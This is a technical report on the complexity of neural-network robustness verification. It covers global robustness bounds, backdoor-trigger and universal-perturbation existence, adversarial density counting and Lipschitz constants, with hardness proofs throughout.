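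Do this to both formulas, using separate variables. Give the clauses of the first formula weight 2 and those of the second weight 1. The lost weight, W − OPT, is

- 0 if both formulas are satisfiable;
- 1 if only the first is;
- 2 if only the second is;
- 3 if neither is.

The answer to SAT-UNSAT is therefore yes exactly when δ* = W − 1.

Confirming an exact value of δ* is therefore harder than checking robustness at one level, unless NP = coNP. D^p contains NP, so if a D^p-complete problem were in coNP, all of NP would be too.

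### Perturbing every input

A perturbation that leaves t unchanged makes sense for a patch or an occlusion, which changes only part of an image. An L∞ perturbation, however, can change every input, including t, by up to ε. The hardness results also hold for L∞ perturbations (worked out here).

As before, replacing each formula input xₐ by 1/2 + (xₐ − 1/2)/(2ε) makes the literal units steep enough that changing each input by ε can turn the centre into any assignment. Changing t by ε now shifts the score W·t by Wε, which is 1/2 when ε = 1/(2W).

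An input at the centre with W·t = OPT + 1/2 can then leave class 1, because the perturbation lowers W·t by 1/2 and raises M_w to OPT. So δ* = OPT + 1/2 if OPT < W. If OPT = W, then δ* = W, because t cannot exceed 1. Rounding δ* down gives OPT in both cases, and the SAT-UNSAT question becomes whether δ* = W − 1/2.

This ε shrinks as the weights grow. For a fixed ε of at most 1/2, a simpler construction drops t, gives class 1 the constant score 0, and keeps the steeper units. The best assignment has confidence OPT, and moving it to the centre gives a tie, so δ* = OPT. However, class 1 never has positive confidence, which makes this network a less natural classifier.

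### No useful approximation

A rough estimate of δ* may be enough for a designer, and it is easy to get for the networks with scores W·t and M_w(x). For any assignment, either it or its opposite satisfies at least half of the total weight W, so OPT is between W/2 and W, and the answer W is wrong by a factor of at most 2.

No such estimate is possible for some other networks, as an example constructed for this report shows. In this example, class 1 has the constant score m − 1/2 and class 2 has the score max(M(x), m·t), where M is the unweighted CNF network of a formula φ with m clauses. The perturbation again moves the formula inputs by up to 1/2 and leaves t unchanged.

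If φ is unsatisfiable, M(x) is at most m − 1, which is always below the score of class 1. The class then depends only on t, which the perturbation does not affect, so δ* = 0. If φ is satisfiable, take t = 0 and x at the centre. The scores are m − 1/2 and 0, but moving x to a satisfying assignment raises the second score to m. No input has confidence above m − 1/2, so δ* = m − 1/2.

An algorithm that estimated δ* to within a constant factor would have to return 0 in the first case and a positive number in the second, so it would decide whether φ is satisfiable. No polynomial-time algorithm can therefore estimate δ* this closely unless P = NP. The same is true for a factor that grows with the size of the network. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen assume that the classifier assigns each class to at least one input, and the input t ensures this for every φ.

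If the perturbation can also move t, inputs near the boundary can cross it and δ* is no longer 0, but it can be made as small as one likes. Suppose ε is below 1/4 and η is a positive number below 1/2. Use the steeper literal units, and replace m·t by a piecewise linear function of t that has the values

- 0 for t up to 1/4;
- m − 1/2 − η at t = 1/2 − ε;
- m − 1/2 + η from t = 1/2 + ε onwards.

If φ is unsatisfiable, the boundary is at t = 1/2. All class 2 inputs, and the class 1 inputs that can reach the boundary, have confidence at most η, so δ* = η. If φ is satisfiable, the centre with t = 0 still gives δ* = m − 1/2. Since η can be exponentially small, approximating δ* remains hard even within an exponentially large factor.

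This limits what a solver can guarantee if it is stopped early. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier VHAGaR maintains lower and upper bounds on δ* that are valid at any moment, but unless P = NP, no polynomial time limit can ensure that their ratio is small on every network.

### The largest robust radius

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compare going from checking one δ to finding δ* with going, in local verification, from checking one ε to finding the largest ε at which a network is robust at x₀. The comparison also holds for the complexity classes (worked here).

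Let r* be the smallest distance from x₀ to an input outside its class. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes finding r* by bisection, which searches for an adversarial example within some radius, then shrinks the radius if it finds one and enlarges it if not. For L∞ distance, r* is again the optimum of a linear program for some activation pattern, so bisection finds it exactly with polynomially many NP queries.

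For hardness, give class 1 the constant score 2W and class 2 the score M_w(x) + 2W·t. At x₀, all formula inputs are 1/2 and t is 0. All inputs can now move, including t. Class 2 catches up when

t ≥ 1 − M_w(x)/(2W).

Since M_w is at most W, t must be at least 1/2. At that radius every formula input can reach 0 or 1, so the best assignment is available and r* = 1 − OPT/(2W). In the example with weights 5 and 3, r* = 11/16, and the score of class 2 at that radius is 5 + 16 · 11/16 = 16. Computing r* gives OPT, so the local problem is as hard as the global one.

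| Question | Local, at x₀ | Global, for a fixed ε | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the network robust at a given level? | r* > r | δ* < δ | coNP-complete |
| Is this the exact value? | r* = k | δ* = k | D^p-complete |
| What is the value? | r* | δ* | FP^NP-complete |

Asking for an optimum therefore causes the increase in complexity, and running the network a second time does not add to it. The complexity of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities, increases in the same way. According to *The Polynomial Hierarchy*, deciding whether a tour of at most a given length exists is NP-complete, checking the exact length of the shortest tour is D^p-complete, and computing that length is FP^NP-complete.

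Earlier work on local optimisation established only a lower bound, NP-hardness. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves that, for ReLU networks, it is NP-hard to find the perturbation with the largest loss (a measure of the output's error) within a fixed box around an input. It credits the result essentially to Katz and colleagues.

*Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) contains a theorem that finding the largest safe radius is NP-hard in the L0 norm, which counts how many coordinates change. But the proof only gives the number of network evaluations that a grid search needs in the worst case. This doesn't prove that the problem is hard, because another algorithm could be faster. A construction by Weng and colleagues shows that the theorem is nevertheless correct.

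### Approximating the radius

Weng and colleagues studied whether a fast algorithm could at least approximate r* in the L1 norm. They start from the set cover problem, which is to choose as few of the given sets as possible so that together they contain every element. For example, given the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {3, 4}, the smallest cover of the elements 1 to 4 consists of {1, 2} and {3, 4}.

Their network has one input uⱼ, between 0 and 1, for each of the d sets. It processes the inputs in three steps:

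1. For each set, it computes a value that is positive only if uⱼ is above 1 − 1/d.
2. For each element, it takes the maximum of these values over all sets that contain the element.
3. It outputs the minimum over all elements.

At the starting point, where every input is 0, the output is −1/d. The output becomes positive only if the inputs close to 1 correspond to sets that cover every element. Moving one input that far adds slightly more than 1 − 1/d to the L1 distance, so r* is 1 − 1/d times the size of the smallest cover. In the example, d = 3 and r* = 2 · 2/3 = 4/3. In the L0 norm, the distance equals the size of the smallest cover, which proves that case is NP-hard (worked here).

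Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the smallest cover of n elements to within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. Weng and colleagues conclude that the same limit applies to approximating the L1 radius of a network with n neurons. However, n counts only the elements in the set cover result, and the network also needs neurons for the sets and for the maxima. In terms of the number of neurons, the proof still gives a logarithmic factor, but the constant in front of the logarithm may be smaller than 1.

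They also derive a stronger result from the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that deciding satisfiability of 3-CNF formulas requires exponential time. If the conjecture is true, the approximation takes more than 2^(nᶜ) steps for some fixed c > 0, up to lower-order terms in the exponent.

Steep networks rule out much larger approximation factors (derived here). The scores are again m − 1/2 and max(M(x), m·t), but the literal units are now K times as steep. The starting point is the centre with t = 0, where the confidence is m − 1/2. If φ is satisfiable, moving an L∞ distance of 1/(2K) is enough to change the class. If φ is unsatisfiable, t has to rise to 1 − 1/(2m), which is at least 1/2. The distances in the two cases therefore differ by a factor of at least K, which can be exponentially large.

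Weng and colleagues' smaller factor applies to networks whose output changes much more slowly. Their network's output never changes by more than the largest change in any input, so even a strict limit on how fast the output can change does not make the radius easy to approximate.

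## Which robustness questions do alternating quantifiers make harder?

The alternating quantifiers in the definition of the minimal globally robust bound can be eliminated because confidence levels are ordered, so one level can represent all the others. Inputs, perturbations and backdoor triggers have no such order. When the outer quantifier ranges over them, the problem can move from the first level of the polynomial hierarchy to the second, Σ₂ᵖ or Π₂ᵖ. Sontag's theorem gives the upper bounds, but each lower bound needs its own proof.

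### What Sontag's theorem says

Sontag's theorem covers statements about real numbers that start with k alternating blocks of quantifiers, followed by linear conditions joined by "and", "or" and "not". For fixed k, deciding whether such a statement is true is complete for Σₖᵖ if the first block is "exists", and for Πₖᵖ if it is "for all". Σ₁ᵖ is NP and Π₁ᵖ is coNP.

Wurm applies the theorem by writing the network as part of F. A hidden unit with weighted sum z and output y contributes the condition

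(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0).

The unit outputs y are extra variables that also need quantifiers, but they add no alternation because x determines them. "Exists x" becomes "exists x and y such that y are the unit outputs at x and…", while "for all x" becomes "for all x and y, if y are the unit outputs at x, then…". A question about a network's inputs is therefore no higher in the polynomial hierarchy than its quantifiers over those inputs place it. For global robustness, the unit outputs of both copies of the network join the single "for all" block, so the question stays in coNP.

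The pattern of quantifiers gives only an upper bound on a question's complexity. For example, "Is there a class that every input gets?" has the form "exists, for all", but there are only a few classes to try. The question is the same as literal global robustness, which is in coNP.

### Backdoor triggers

A backdoored network behaves normally until an input carries a trigger, such as a small patch of fixed pixel values, which forces a target class whatever the rest of the image shows. Wurm asks, for a given patch position, target class and finite alphabet of pixel values:

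does a trigger exist such that all inputs carrying it get the target class?

Deciding whether there is a trigger that works on every input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem is in Σ₂ᵖ because a trigger is short, and checking that it works on every input is in coNP.

The hardness proof starts from a 3-CNF formula φ whose variables are split into two groups. Deciding whether some assignment to the first group makes φ false for every assignment to the second is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Wurm feeds the variables into the CNF network M. The patch consists of the first group's inputs and the alphabet is {0, 1}, so a trigger is an assignment to the first group. Class 1 has score M, and the target, class 2, has constant score m − 1/2. If some assignment to the second group still satisfies φ, then M = m on that input and the trigger fails. Otherwise, M is at most m − 1 on every input containing the trigger, so the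 trigger works.

In the formula φ = (a or b or b) and (a or not b or not b), a is in the first group and b is in the second. The trigger a = 0 works because b can satisfy only one clause and M stays below 1.5, but a = 1 fails because it makes both clauses true.

This proof relies on the finite alphabet. At a = 1/2, the CNF network gives both "a" and "not a" the value 0, so an attacker who can use any real number can avoid choosing a truth value. For the formula (a or not a or a), neither 0 nor 1 works as a trigger, but 1/2 does, because it makes M = 0. Wurm suggests this may be why scanners that search over continuous pixel values sometimes reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted, and leaves open whether the real-valued problem is Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

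It is, and a penalty for refusing to choose is enough to prove it (worked here). Let P(t) be 1 for t between 3/8 and 5/8, and 0 for t up to 1/4 and from 3/4 onwards, with straight lines in between. Make the literal units steeper, so that they reach their full value at 3/8 and 5/8. Then replace the score of class 1 by

R(x) = M(x) + m · (sum of P(xₐ) over the first group).

A trigger fails if any of its values is between 3/8 and 5/8, because that raises R to at least m. Any other trigger gives every literal of the first group the value 0 or 1, so it works only if the assignment it rounds to makes φ unsatisfiable. Conversely, an assignment of 0s and 1s adds no penalty, so it works as before. The real-valued problem is therefore Σ₂ᵖ-complete too. Wurm's warning about scanners still holds, because the two versions can have different answers on a given network.

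### One perturbation for every input

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single, barely visible perturbation can make state-of-the-art classifiers misclassify most natural images. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) defines a targeted version, in which one perturbation must make the classifier assign the images in a test dataset to a class the attacker chooses.

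Deciding whether a single perturbation τ fools every image in a given dataset is NP-complete (worked here). The quantifiers don't really alternate, because "for all images" is a finite list of conditions. The problem is in NP because a certificate can give an activation pattern and a wrong class for each perturbed image, and a single linear program then finds τ. If τ has to fool only 90% of the images, the certificate also lists which ones. The problem is NP-hard because a dataset with one image gives the ordinary non-robustness question, which is already NP-hard.

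Over a whole domain, the question becomes

does a τ of size at most ε exist such that for all x in the domain: class(x + τ) ≠ class(x)?

Deciding whether a single perturbation τ can change the class of every input is in Σ₂ᵖ by Sontag's theorem. But if the domain is a box and the perturbed image is clipped back to it, as with pixel values between 0 and 1, the answer is always no (our own derivation). For any τ, let x be the input whose coordinates are 1 where τ is positive and 0 elsewhere. Adding τ to x and clipping gives x again, so its class cannot change.

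If perturbed inputs may leave the domain, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete (worked here). The construction uses the scores R and m − 1/2 with ε = 1/2. In the domain, every coordinate in the first group is fixed at 1/2, like a grey border that all clean images share, and the coordinates in the second group range from −1/2 to 3/2. The penalty puts every clean input in class 1. The perturbation τ can move the border to any values between 0 and 1, and the second group still covers the range from 0 to 1 after the shift. So τ changes the class of every input exactly when the new border works as a trigger.

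### An input that no small change can break

Is there any robust input at all? In symbols,

does an x exist such that for all x′ within ε of x: class(x′) = class(x)?

For g, the answer is yes exactly when ε ≤ 1/2. At ε = 1/2, the last robust input is x = 1, whose neighbourhood runs from 0.5 to 1 and lies in class B.

Wurm studies the opposite claim, that every input can be perturbed so that the network classifies it differently. Attacks that succeed on every sampled input in an evaluation suggest this claim. The problem of deciding whether it holds is in Π₂ᵖ, and Wurm leaves the problem's hardness open.

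Marro and Lombardi proved a version with side conditions, which comes from a defence called Counter-Attack. The defence runs an exact attack on each input it receives and flags the input if another class lies within ε. A change of at most ε cannot fool it, because if x′ is an adversarial example for x, then x is also one for x′, so the defence flags x′. An attacker who may change the input by more than ε has to find an x′ that the network puts in a wrong class, along with every input within ε of x′. Marro and Lombardi show that deciding whether such an x′ exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for inputs of fixed precision. Running the defence only requires solving an NP problem, so attacking it is harder in the worst case. They add that the attack is probably easy in practice if the allowed change is much larger than ε.

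Their proof makes intermediate values unsafe for the attacker, and the penalty P can do the same for real inputs without any side conditions (worked here). Let all inputs lie between 0 and 1 and let ε = 1/4. The inputs of the second group pass through a zigzag Z before they enter M. Z is 0 at 0, 1/2 and 1, and it is 1 at 1/4 and 3/4, with straight lines in between. Wherever x is, its neighbourhood contains both a 0 and a 1 of the zigzag in each coordinate, so x′ can set the second group to any assignment. There is one additional input w. Class 1 has the score m − 1/2 and class 2 has the score

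min(R, m · Z(w)).

The argument has four steps:

1. Every neighbourhood contains inputs with Z(w) = 0, which are in class 1. The neighbourhood of a robust input must therefore lie entirely in class 1.
2. If some first-group input is within 1/4 of 1/2, x′ can move it to 1/2 and choose Z(w) = 1. The penalty then gives class 2 the score m, so x is not robust.
3. Otherwise, all literals of the first group have value 0 or 1 at x. If the second group can satisfy φ, x′ does so with Z(w) = 1, class 2 again gets the score m, and x is not robust.
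4. If some assignment to the first group makes φ unsatisfiable, an input with these 0s and 1s is robust. Its neighbours incur no penalty and round to the same first-group assignment, so M is at most m − 1.

A robust input therefore exists exactly when some assignment to the first group of variables makes φ unsatisfiable. So deciding whether a robust input exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, and deciding Wurm's opposite claim, that no input is robust, is Π₂ᵖ-complete.

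### Choosing parameters that make a network robust

Training for robustness searches for parameters instead of inputs. Marro and Lombardi ask, for one given input x₀:

do valid parameters θ exist such that for all x′ within ε of x₀, the network with parameters θ gives x′ and x₀ the same class?

Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a classifier has valid parameters θ that make it robust at a given input x₀ is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for inputs of fixed precision. (Their published formula requires robustness only if θ is valid, so any invalid θ would satisfy it. Their proof requires both validity and robustness.) In the hardness proof, θ holds the truth values of the first group of variables in a Boolean formula, and the perturbed input x′ encodes those of the second. The classifier always puts x₀ in class 0, and puts any other input in class 1 exactly when the formula is true. Attacking a fixed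 classifier is only NP-complete, and Marro and Lombardi see this gap as a reason why researchers so often break new defences.

The result depends on restricting the network to valid parameters. If all parameters were allowed, setting the last layer's weights to zero would make the network constant and therefore robust. Marro and Lombardi let any polynomial-time test define validity, and their proof allows only parameter values of 0 and 1. In practice, requiring accuracy on the training data would exclude the constant network.

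### Why real weights leave the hierarchy

If the weights are unknown real numbers, Sontag's theorem no longer applies, because F may contain only linear conditions and the product of an unknown weight and an unknown value from the previous layer is not linear. The natural class is then ∃ℝ, which captures the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

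Wurm shows that this happens even without alternation, in the problem of deciding whether a fault in the stored weights can make a network unsafe. The network is unsafe if some weights within given tolerances, together with some input, produce an output in a forbidden region. The problem is ∃ℝ-complete even if every unit uses the identity activation, though with fixed weights that case is a linear program. It remains ∃ℝ-complete if the tolerances shrink as any fixed power of the number of parameters.

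The proof encodes equations of the forms r + s = t and r·s = 1, with unknowns between 1/2 and 2. The network's only input is 1, so an edge from the input with weight r leads to a node with value r. To express r·s = 1, the proof puts another weight q on two edges, as a convolutional layer does with shared weights. The edge from the input gives q, and the edge from the node with value r gives q·r. The output condition requires q = s and q·r = 1.

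A small example, worked out for this report, shows why the earlier kind of proof fails. For positive r, s and t, the equations t·t = 1, r = s + t and r·s = 1 force the weight r to be the golden ratio, about 1.618. This number is irrational, so the weight can't be written exactly with finitely many digits.

With real weights, robust parameter choice has the form "there exist weights such that, for all inputs, a given condition holds". Wurm places the similar problem of repairing a network in ∃∀ℝ, the class one alternation above ∃ℝ, and conjectures that the problem is complete for that class. If the modified weights must come from a finite grid, the repair problem is back in Σ₂ᵖ. It is also in Σ₂ᵖ if only the biases may change, because a bias is added to other values and never multiplied by them (worked here).

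### Counting the exceptions

A user may tolerate adversarial examples if they are rare enough. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the term adversarial density for the share of inputs around a given input that are adversarial. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2021) prove in *ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that deciding whether this share is below a threshold α is PP-complete. PP contains the problems for which a randomised polynomial-time algorithm gives the right answer with probability above 1/2, however small the margin.

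Their proof covers finite sets of inputs. For α = 1/2, the algorithm is essentially to draw one input from the ball and answer "yes" if its class is right. For hardness, they build a network on inputs of 0s and 1s that outputs the right class exactly when the input satisfies a given formula. The share of right answers is then above 1/2 exactly when more than half of all assignments satisfy the formula. (The clauses of this formula may have any number of literals.)

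For real inputs, the share is a ratio of volumes. The problem is still PP-hard (derived here), because sufficiently steep literal units make inputs in all but a tiny part of the volume behave like 0s and 1s. The proof of membership in PP relies on counting inputs and does not carry over to volumes, so I leave membership open for this version.

The PP-completeness result depends on cases where the share of misclassified inputs is extremely close to the threshold. Sampling works well when the share is further away. Huang and colleagues tested ResNet18, an image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset with random changes of up to 12.75 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. For more than 90% of the test images, their test indicated that less than 1% of the inputs within this range were misclassified. This is useful against random noise, but an attacker can search for the inputs that are misclassified.

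*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) studies how to count all inputs in a region that violate a safety property. It proves that this problem is #P-complete on a finite grid. #P is the class of functions that count the short proofs of an NP problem. The proof relies on the hardness construction of Katz and colleagues, whose test for whether a value is 0 or 1 also accepts other values. Sälzer and Lange repaired the test, and with their version each satisfying assignment corresponds to exactly one violating input, which the counting proof needs (derived in this report). The paper's exact algorithm uses a verifier to check whether a region contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. If it contains both, the algorithm halves the region and repeats the checks on each half. In a small example with two input variables, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points (87.7%)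 violate the property.

Global robustness can be measured by two different shares (worked here). The first is the share of close pairs whose classes differ. The doubled network turns this into a count over a single box, so on finite inputs, comparing the share with a threshold is in PP. The second is the share of inputs that are not robust. Testing a single input is already an NP question, so the simplest upper bound for comparing this share with a threshold is PP^NP, the version of PP whose algorithms may query an NP solver. For g with ε = 0.1, 20% of inputs are not robust, but only 5% of pairs differ in class when x and the perturbation are drawn uniformly. Wurm lists the counting versions of verification problems as open and expects those with one quantifier block to be #P-complete. It is also open here whether comparing the second share with a threshold is PP^NP-complete.

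### What a robustness verifier can and cannot decide

A complete robustness verifier solves coNP problems, and polynomially many calls to one are enough to compute δ*. If polynomially many calls were also enough to solve a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem, Σ₂ᵖ would equal P^NP and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P^NP. Wurm concludes that, unless the hierarchy collapses this way, no complete method can reduce the search for backdoors to polynomially many verifier calls. The same holds for the other Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems in the table. It also holds for PP, because Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time algorithm with a PP solver can decide every problem in the hierarchy.

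| Question | Quantifiers | Complexity | Are polynomially many verifier calls enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the network globally robust at δ? | for all x, x′ | coNP-complete | yes |
| Does one perturbation fool every image in a list? | exists τ | NP-complete | yes |
| Does a trigger exist? | exists τ, for all x | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | not unless the hierarchy collapses |
| Does one perturbation fool a whole domain, without clipping? | exists τ, for all x | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | not unless the hierarchy collapses |
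| Does a robust input exist? | exists x, for all x′ | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | not unless the hierarchy collapses |
| Do valid robust parameters exist, at fixed precision? | exists θ, for all x′ | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | not unless the hierarchy collapses |
| Can a fault in real weights cause an unsafe output? | exist θ, x | ∃ℝ-complete | not known |
| Is the adversarial share below α, on finite inputs? | a count | PP-complete | not unless the hierarchy collapses |

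A verifier can try the candidate triggers one by one, but this is practical only for very small patches. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels with 256 grey levels already allows 256⁹ triggers, about 4.7 × 10²¹, so scanners such as Neural Cleanse search heuristically. One verifier call can confirm that a trigger found this way works on every input, but failing to find one does not prove that the network is clean.

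## How much does the doubling cost in theory, and when can it be avoided?

Self-composition keeps global robustness in coNP, but it squares the number of cases an exhaustive search must check. The squaring matters less when the network has few inputs, and some questions about pairs of inputs avoid it entirely. For example, the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, can be computed from a single copy of the network.

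### Patterns and regions

For a network with s = 20 hidden units, checking local robustness by trying all 2ˢ activation patterns requires solving about a million linear programs. Checking global robustness by trying all 4ˢ pairs of patterns requires about 1.1 × 10¹². At a thousand programs per second, the local check takes 17 minutes and the global check takes 35 years.

With few inputs, most of these patterns never occur. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches between on and off along a hyperplane. The s hyperplanes cut the input space into linear regions, one for each pattern that occurs away from the boundaries. For a fixed number of inputs d, the number of regions grows like sᵈ, and the number of pairs of regions grows like s²ᵈ.

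For s = 100 and d = 3, these estimates are 10⁶ and 10¹². The exact maximum is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700 = 166,751 regions, which gives about 2.8 × 10¹⁰ pairs. Both counts are far smaller than the 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) conceivable patterns of a single copy.

Deeper networks can be handled layer by layer. Within each region created by the earlier layers, the next layer's units are affine functions of the input, so their hyperplanes divide that region further. With h hidden layers of at most w units each, there are at most about wʰᵈ regions and w²ʰᵈ pairs of regions.

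### Why the dimension stays in the exponent

A better algorithm might keep d out of the exponent of the input length N. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d)·Nᶜ, where f is any function and c does not depend on d. For N = 1,000 and d = 10, 2ᵈ·N² is about 10⁹ steps, whereas Nᵈ is 10³⁰.

Two standard conjectures can rule out such algorithms. The first is that no W[1]-hard problem is fixed-parameter tractable. A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard, in this sense, as finding k vertices in a graph that are all connected to one another, with k as the parameter. The second, the exponential time hypothesis, is that no algorithm decides 3-CNF satisfiability in 2^o(n) steps, where n is the number of variables and o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n. The second conjecture implies the first, and also implies that finding the k vertices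 takes time with an exponent proportional to k.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, prove that deciding whether a network with one hidden layer has a positive output anywhere is W[1]-hard in d. They start from a graph whose vertices have k colours and ask whether one vertex of each colour can be chosen so that all the chosen vertices are connected. The network has one input per colour. Every vertex gets a whole number as its label, and setting an input to a label selects that vertex. The output f is a sum of functions with narrow spikes of height 1:

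- for each colour, a function with a spike at every label of that colour;
- for each pair of colours, a function of the sum of their two inputs, with a spike wherever this sum equals the labels of two connected vertices added together.

There are T = k + k(k − 1)/2 of these functions. The output reaches T if the graph contains the required vertices and is at most T − 1 otherwise.

The labels must give each pair of one red and one blue vertex a different sum. Suppose the red vertices have labels 1 and 2, the blue ones have labels 3 and 4, and the only edge joins 1 and 4. The unconnected vertices 2 and 3 also add up to 5, so the network would wrongly accept them. If the blue labels are 4 and 8 instead, the four possible sums are 5, 9, 6 and 10, which are all different.

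This network has k inputs regardless of the graph's size, whereas the CNF network needs one input per variable. An algorithm that is fast for small d would therefore find small sets of connected vertices quickly. Under the exponential time hypothesis, no algorithm decides positivity in time f(d)·N^o(d) for any function f, so going through the regions one by one is essentially optimal.

The same lower bound holds for local and global robustness (derived here). Let A be the largest label, and let each input range from 0 to 2A + 2. At the centre of this domain, every input equals A + 1, which is beyond the last spike, so the output is 0. After the domain is rescaled to the unit cube, f can replace the CNF network M in the earlier proofs, with T in place of m. The scores T − 1/2 and f(x) give the bound for local robustness and literal global robustness, and the scores T·t and f(x) give it for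 the confidence-based definitions. These constructions have at most k + 1 inputs.

### Is the factor 2 in the exponent necessary?

The lower bound is often written s^Ω(d), meaning that the exponent is at least c·d for some positive constant c. The proof does not determine c, so running times of s^(d/10), sᵈ and s²ᵈ are all compatible with the bound. It therefore does not establish whether pairs of inputs require twice the exponent. Even for one copy, Froese and colleagues leave open whether an exponent of c·d with c < 1 is possible.

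The factor 2 is unnecessary in some cases, such as when the network has only one input (an example worked out for this report). The network's regions are then intervals, which can be merged into longer intervals of constant class. For a confident input, the nearest input of another class lies just beyond one end of the merged interval containing it. One pass from left to right can therefore check the asymmetric definition in about s steps rather than s².

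A very small ε also helps, for any fixed number of inputs d (worked here). If ε is smaller than every gap between regions that don't touch, only touching pairs matter. In a network with one hidden layer and hyperplanes in general position, exactly d hyperplanes meet at each corner, so 2ᵈ regions surround it and form at most 4ᵈ pairs. Any two touching regions share at least one corner, so counting the pairs at every corner includes all the relevant ones. For s = 100 and d = 3, there are at most 64 × 161,700, or about 10 million, relevant pairs instead of 28 billion. For fixed d, the number again grows like sᵈ.

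But general position is a real restriction. If no unit has a bias, all the hyperplanes pass through the origin, so all the regions meet there and every pair of regions is relevant, however small ε is.

Checking a condition on pairs of inputs does not always require a search through pairs. Injectivity, for example, is violated when two different inputs have the same output. Froese and colleagues report that for one hidden layer, injectivity can be decided in time (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial, which is faster than listing even the single regions when s is large. With two hidden layers, the problem becomes W[1]-hard in d.

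### One copy is enough for the Lipschitz constant

Global Lipschitz robustness bounds the change in an output in proportion to the change in the input:

for all x and x′: |N(x′) − N(x)| ≤ L · (distance between x and x′).

The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant. Its definition compares two inputs, but it can be computed from single regions if the domain is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. In each region, the network is an affine map whose coefficients form the gradient. Along the line from x to x′, the output changes in each region by at most the size of the gradient times the length of the line in that region. The total change is therefore at most the largest gradient size times the distance from x to x′. Two points in the region with the largest gradient can attain this bound, so the Lipschitz constant equals the largest gradient size.

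How we measure the gradient's size depends on how we measure distance. If every coordinate can change by up to ε, all the changes can push the output in the same direction, so the size is the sum of the absolute coefficients. For example, the output 2x₁ − 3x₂ can change by up to 5ε. For L1 distance, the size is the largest absolute coefficient, and for Euclidean distance it is the gradient's Euclidean length.

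One activation pattern is therefore enough to prove that the constant exceeds a given value. The pattern must hold on a full region, not just at a boundary point. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has constant 1, but treating both units as on at x = 0 would give a slope of 2. Requiring z > 0 for units that are on and z < 0 for units that are off prevents this error (derived here for units whose z is not constantly zero). An exhaustive search then checks 2ˢ patterns instead of 4ˢ, or about sᵈ regions instead of s²ᵈ pairs.

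The convexity of the domain also matters, as an example worked out for this report shows. If g is restricted to inputs that are at most 1/4 or at least 3/4, its gradient is 0 on both parts, but its outputs at 1/4 and 3/4 still differ by 2.

On the full interval, the Lipschitz constant of g is the size of its steepest slope, 4, so a perturbation of size ε changes the score by at most 4ε. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 0.4, the exact value found earlier. For ε = 0.6, the bound is 2.4, but the score ranges from −1 to 1, so it cannot change by more than 2. The bound is exact up to ε = 1/2, the width of the steep region.

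The constant also gives an upper limit on δ*, the highest confidence at which some input can still be pushed into another class (derived here). To reach a tie, a perturbation must remove the whole lead of the original class. If L bounds the Lipschitz constants of all differences between two scores, then δ* ≤ εL. For g and ε = 0.1, both sides are 0.4. But the limit is loose if the network is steep only far from the decision boundary. Consider the score

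1.5 − 4·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 1/4)

against a constant score of 0. The slope is −4 up to x = 1/4 and −1 afterwards, and the boundary is at 3/4. With ε = 0.1, δ* is only 0.1, yet the Lipschitz constant still gives 0.4.

### Computing the constant is still hard

The problem remains hard without the second copy. According to Froese and colleagues, Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues extend this result to every Lᵖ distance, including L1 and L∞, and show that the problem is also W[1]-hard in d, with the same lower bound on running time as for positivity.

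Their proof modifies the spike network by adding an input y and replacing every old input xᵢ with xᵢ + T·y, so raising y moves all the old inputs at once. Each of the T spike functions contributes a slope of 8T in y wherever it is rising. If the required vertices exist, all T functions can rise together, which gives a slope of 8T². Otherwise, each region has at least one function that is 0 throughout it, and the constant is at most 8T² − 8. With two colours, T is 3, so the constant is at least 72 in the first case and at most 64 in the second.

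With two hidden layers, no polynomial-time algorithm can even roughly estimate the Lipschitz constant unless P = NP, for the same reason as with the largest output change. Applying ReLU to the output of a one-hidden-layer network gives a two-hidden-layer network whose Lipschitz constant is 0 if the original output is never positive and positive otherwise, and telling these cases apart is NP-hard. This argument doesn't work for one hidden layer, because a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether such a network is zero everywhere.

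Limiting a network to a single input does not help if the network can be arbitrarily deep. Li, Liu and You (2026) show this in *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* with a "tent" function that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Applying it n times produces 2ⁿ straight pieces with only a few units per layer. Li and colleagues use these pieces to divide the unit interval into 2ⁿ short intervals, one for each assignment to n logical variables. On each interval, every satisfied clause adds a spike of slope 2ⁿ⁺¹. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy.

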